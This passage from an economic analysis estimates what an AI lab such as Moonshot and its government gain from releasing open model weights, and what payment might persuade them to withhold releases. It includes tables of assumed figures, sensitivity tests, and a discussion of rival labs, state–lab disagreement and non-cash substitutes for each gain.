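The fee is uncertain because the largest hosts had not agreed to it when the talks became public in August. China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026) notes that a deal could be the first big revenue-sharing agreement between a Chinese AI company and a major American cloud. Some smaller hosts do pay. 腾讯科技's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了* reports that the Chinese firm Chinasoft International has publicly said it will share revenue from Kimi tokens.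 It also counts at least ten hosts selling K3, and several still charged about the same price as Moonshot a month after the weights came out. That suggests a substantial market outside Moonshot's API, but nobody has published its size.

Extra capital is the hardest benefit to attribute. Moonshot set out to raise $1 billion to $2 billion in July and got $3.5 billion, according to *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation*. In the middle column, openness accounts for $50 million of the excess. If Moonshot spent that on machines that paid for themselves in ten months, the payback period DeepSeek aims for, they would bring in $60 million in a year, $10 million more than they cost. Hiring adds $3 million, and goodwill adds $10 million.

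### A state that backs its labs

The state takes the start-up's net gain and adds what the release is worth to the rest of the country. To estimate the savings, it can start from Nagle and Yue's reported estimate of what users worldwide would have lost without open models in 2025. There is little evidence for the remaining entries, especially those for prestige and influence.

| | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
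|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' yearly savings worldwide, 2025 | 350 | 800 | 1,230 | Reported range; middle rounded |
| Growth since then | 2 times | 4 times | 6 times | Assumed |
| Share of savings in this country | 10% | 20% | 30% | Assumed |
| Part due to this one release | 5% | 10% | 20% | Assumed |
| Domestic users' savings | 4 | 64 | 443 | Calculated |
| Part that other domestic firms lose | 100% | 50% | 20% | Assumed |
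| Other domestic firms' lost profit | −4 | −32 | −89 | Calculated |
| Prestige | 0 | 20 | 250 | Assumed |
| Influence abroad | −10 | 10 | 100 | Assumed |
| Gain per year outside the lab | −10 | 62 | 704 | Calculated |
| Years' worth | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.8 | Assumed |
| The start-up's net gain | −72 | 18 | 315 | Calculated above |
| Damage from misuse at home | −200 | −40 | 0 | Assumed |
| **Net gain** | **−279** | **40** | **About 1,580** | Calculated |

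The middle result is 62 × 1.0 + 18 − 40 = 40. One release probably accounts for only a small part of users' savings because most of them could use another open model. Moonshot recommends running K3 on at least 64 AI chips (Commey 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*), which means many hospitals and factories would have to rent the model from a host even though they could download it for free.

The high result is five times the start-up's own, but it depends on the government valuing prestige at $250 million a year and expecting no damage from misuse. If the government expected $200 million of damage instead, its net gain in the high column would still be about $1.38 billion. In the middle column, the same damage would turn its gain of $40 million into a loss of $120 million, and it would want the lab to stop.

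### Which assumptions matter most

Changing one assumption at a time in the start-up's middle column gives these results:

| Change | Net gain |
|---|---|
| None | 18 |
| Openness brings in 10% of API sales | 6 |
| Openness brings in 40% of API sales | 43 |
| A closed lab couldn't raise its price | 41 |
| A closed lab could raise its price by 20% | −5 |
| Gains halve every 6 months | 13 |
| Gains halve every 18 months | 33 |
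| The lab only has to delay the weights by 6 months | 7 |
| The lab gives up all open releases for 10 years | 117 |
| The same, with the yearly gain growing by 30% a year | 470 |

The minimum payment depends most on the length of the promise. Moonshot released a new main model about every three months in the first half of 2026, so a lab paid to withhold one model could soon publish a better one. A payer would probably want a promise that covered several years. The lab would then forgo the gain for that whole period, because each new release would have renewed it. A gain of $18 million a year for ten years is worth $117 million after discounting. If the gain grew by 30% a year, it would be worth $470 million, close to what Moonshot's owners would lose if the promise lowered the company's valuation by 1%.

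If gains halve every nine months, about 40% of the total arrives in the first six months, so a six-month delay costs 7. This assumes the lab would still want to publish the older weights afterwards.

The net gain also depends heavily on the share of API sales credited to openness. It reaches zero when that share is about 6%, so an analyst would have to know whether openness brings in one customer in twenty or one in five. The price a closed lab could charge is even harder to know. In the middle column, a difference of ten percentage points in that price is worth $23 million a year, which is more than the net gain. The gross margin matters less, since using DeepSeek's reported API margin of 82.9% lowers the middle result only from $18 million to $12 million a year.

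Revenue growth widens the range of prices without necessarily raising the middle one. Z.ai had an ARR of $1.6 billion in August, according to 晚点LatePost, more than five times Moonshot's figure for June. If the start-up's API revenue and the hosts' sales were both five times as large, its net gain would be −356, 11 or 977. In the middle column, open and closed service profits nearly cancel out at any size. A large lab's price could therefore be modest, but outsiders would find it even harder to guess.

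### When other labs publish or hold back

A release keeps its value only until users can get something equally good elsewhere. Commey treats each way of getting a substitute as a separate random event with a constant rate, so that the rates add up. The same method can value a lab's lead over other open models. Suppose the release is worth g a year until one of n rivals publishes an equal model, and each rival would do so at an average rate of λ a year. The release is then worth

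$$V = \frac{g}{n\lambda + \ln(1+r)}$$

Suppose a lab gains $40 million a year while its open model leads, and each rival would need a year on average to catch up. With four rivals, the lead lasts about three months and is worth $10 million. If one rival stops publishing, the value rises only to $13 million, but going from two rivals to one raises it from $19 million to $37 million. Each lab that agrees to stop therefore raises the payment needed to stop the remaining ones, as long as their users want openness.

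But the value of keeping a model closed also rises when others don't release theirs openly. Free models already public stay available but fall further behind over time. Under the formula for API income in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, a firm with a model of quality 110 would earn twice as much from its API if the best free model were at 90 instead of 100. That firm may decide that keeping its model closed is worth more than having the open market to itself.

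| Situation (all values invented) | If it publishes | If it stays closed | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable weights are already free | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Others hold back, and most users want free weights | 150 | 90 | 60 |
| Others hold back, and most users will pay for an API | 150 | 170 | −20 |

The last releaser's price rises from 10 to 60 in the second row and falls to zero in the third. A lab short of chips or a platform like Meta is more likely to be in the second row, because it gains from wide use and can't earn much more by selling access. A lab with plenty of chips and business customers is more likely to be in the third.

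Paying the leading labs to stop releasing open models could also encourage new labs to enter. Habibi predicts that when good open models exist, only larger firms find it worthwhile to develop a new model, but when the open models are modest, small firms do too. The new labs might well release their weights, since, as ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* observes, an open model attracts attention more easily than a closed one that nobody wants to pay for.

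### When the lab and its government disagree

In the middle columns above, the lab would accept $18 million, but the release is worth $40 million to the country as a whole. If someone pays the lab $18 million, its owners are no worse off, but the rest of the country still loses $22 million in savings, prestige and influence, net of the benefit from less misuse. The government might also want that $22 million before it consented, which would bring the total to $40 million. Adding the lab's $18 million to the country's $40 million would give $58 million and count the lab's gain twice.

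If the offer went only to the Chinese government, it could accept $40 million and order Moonshot to keep its weights private, but Moonshot's owners would lose $18 million unless officials passed some of the money on. Paying only Moonshot might not work either, because Chinese officials have already told it not to take American capital without permission and could presumably block an American payment too. An American lab probably has more freedom to accept an offer, because its government encourages open release without requiring it.

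Damage from misuse can make the lab's price higher than the state's. Commey writes a lab's payoff as

$$U_L = \pi - \chi J$$

where π is its profit, J is the harm the release does to society, and χ is the share of that harm the lab bears. If a release raises profit by $20 million, causes $40 million of harm at home, and costs the lab 5% of that in lawsuits and fines, the lab gains $18 million. Its country loses $20 million. The government would then want the release stopped for its own sake, and a foreign payer might need to offer nothing.

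There is evidence that Chinese labs and their government disagree about openness, with each sometimes favouring more of it than the other. Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models on security grounds, according to The Next Web's *China’s free AI models may not stay free, Goldman says*, while labs such as MiniMax were publishing ever larger ones. ChinaTalk describes the reverse, with labs moving towards closed models while the Communist Party promotes open source. A lab that is moving towards closed models might welcome an offer that its government would dislike. Goldman Sachs has suggested that Chinese labs could instead charge cloud firms for "paid weights", as Moonshot now does. The Next Web points out that this might raise revenue but reduce adoption, which would suit the lab better than the state.

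### What could replace each gain

A payer can sometimes replace a gain directly for less than its cash value. The table shows which gains a payer could replace with money, which with access to models or computing, and which with public recognition.

| Gain | Money | Models or computing | Public recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service income and licence fees | Yes | Yes, if chips are scarce | No |
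| Cheaper AI for the lab's own products | Yes | Yes | No |
| Independence from suppliers | Partly | Only if nobody can withdraw it | No |
| Easier hiring | Mostly | Partly | Partly |
| Developers' goodwill | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| The founder's belief in openness | Perhaps not | Perhaps not | Perhaps not |
| Domestic users' savings | Yes | Yes | No |
| National prestige | Little | Partly | Yes |
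| Influence abroad | Little | Partly | Little |

If a lab has customers waiting, giving it computing hardware could be the cheapest way to replace what it would lose. If the machines earned back their purchase price in ten months, as at DeepSeek, $5 million worth could bring in the start-up's $18 million over three years, before running costs. But the lab might use them to train a stronger model, which matters if the payer doubts that the lab will keep its promise. An American payer would have trouble offering hardware to Moonshot in particular, because a White House official has accused it of training K3 on restricted Nvidia chips.

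Access to a closed model can replace cheap AI only for as long as the access lasts. If Meta stopped publishing its weights in return for discounted use of a rival's model, it would again depend on a supplier. Meta could avoid that dependence by getting a private copy of the rival's weights, or chips of its own, instead. Because Meta already has its own models, it would need less protection against losing access than a country without a leading lab.

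If a state subsidizes AI for domestic users to replace what they save from open weights, the lab may take part of the subsidy. In the model by Xu and colleagues, a small subsidy for a developer's use of AI can lead a lab to give up its low-fee strategy. The lab then becomes less open and raises its fee by more than the subsidy, so the developer pays more than before, and adapting the model costs more too. A state would therefore want to limit the lab's prices as well as provide a subsidy, or to secure private copies for the organisations it most wanted to help.

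Recognition is worth more to a state than to most labs. Some of the treaty proposals reviewed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* would create an international body to certify countries that meet AI standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with the rest. Helping to found such a body could give China some of the standing it gets from open models, and the trade rules would make staying outside more costly. Recognition would do much less to replace China's influence over foreign users, because a Kenyan bank that could no longer download new Qwen weights would probably build on another country's model.
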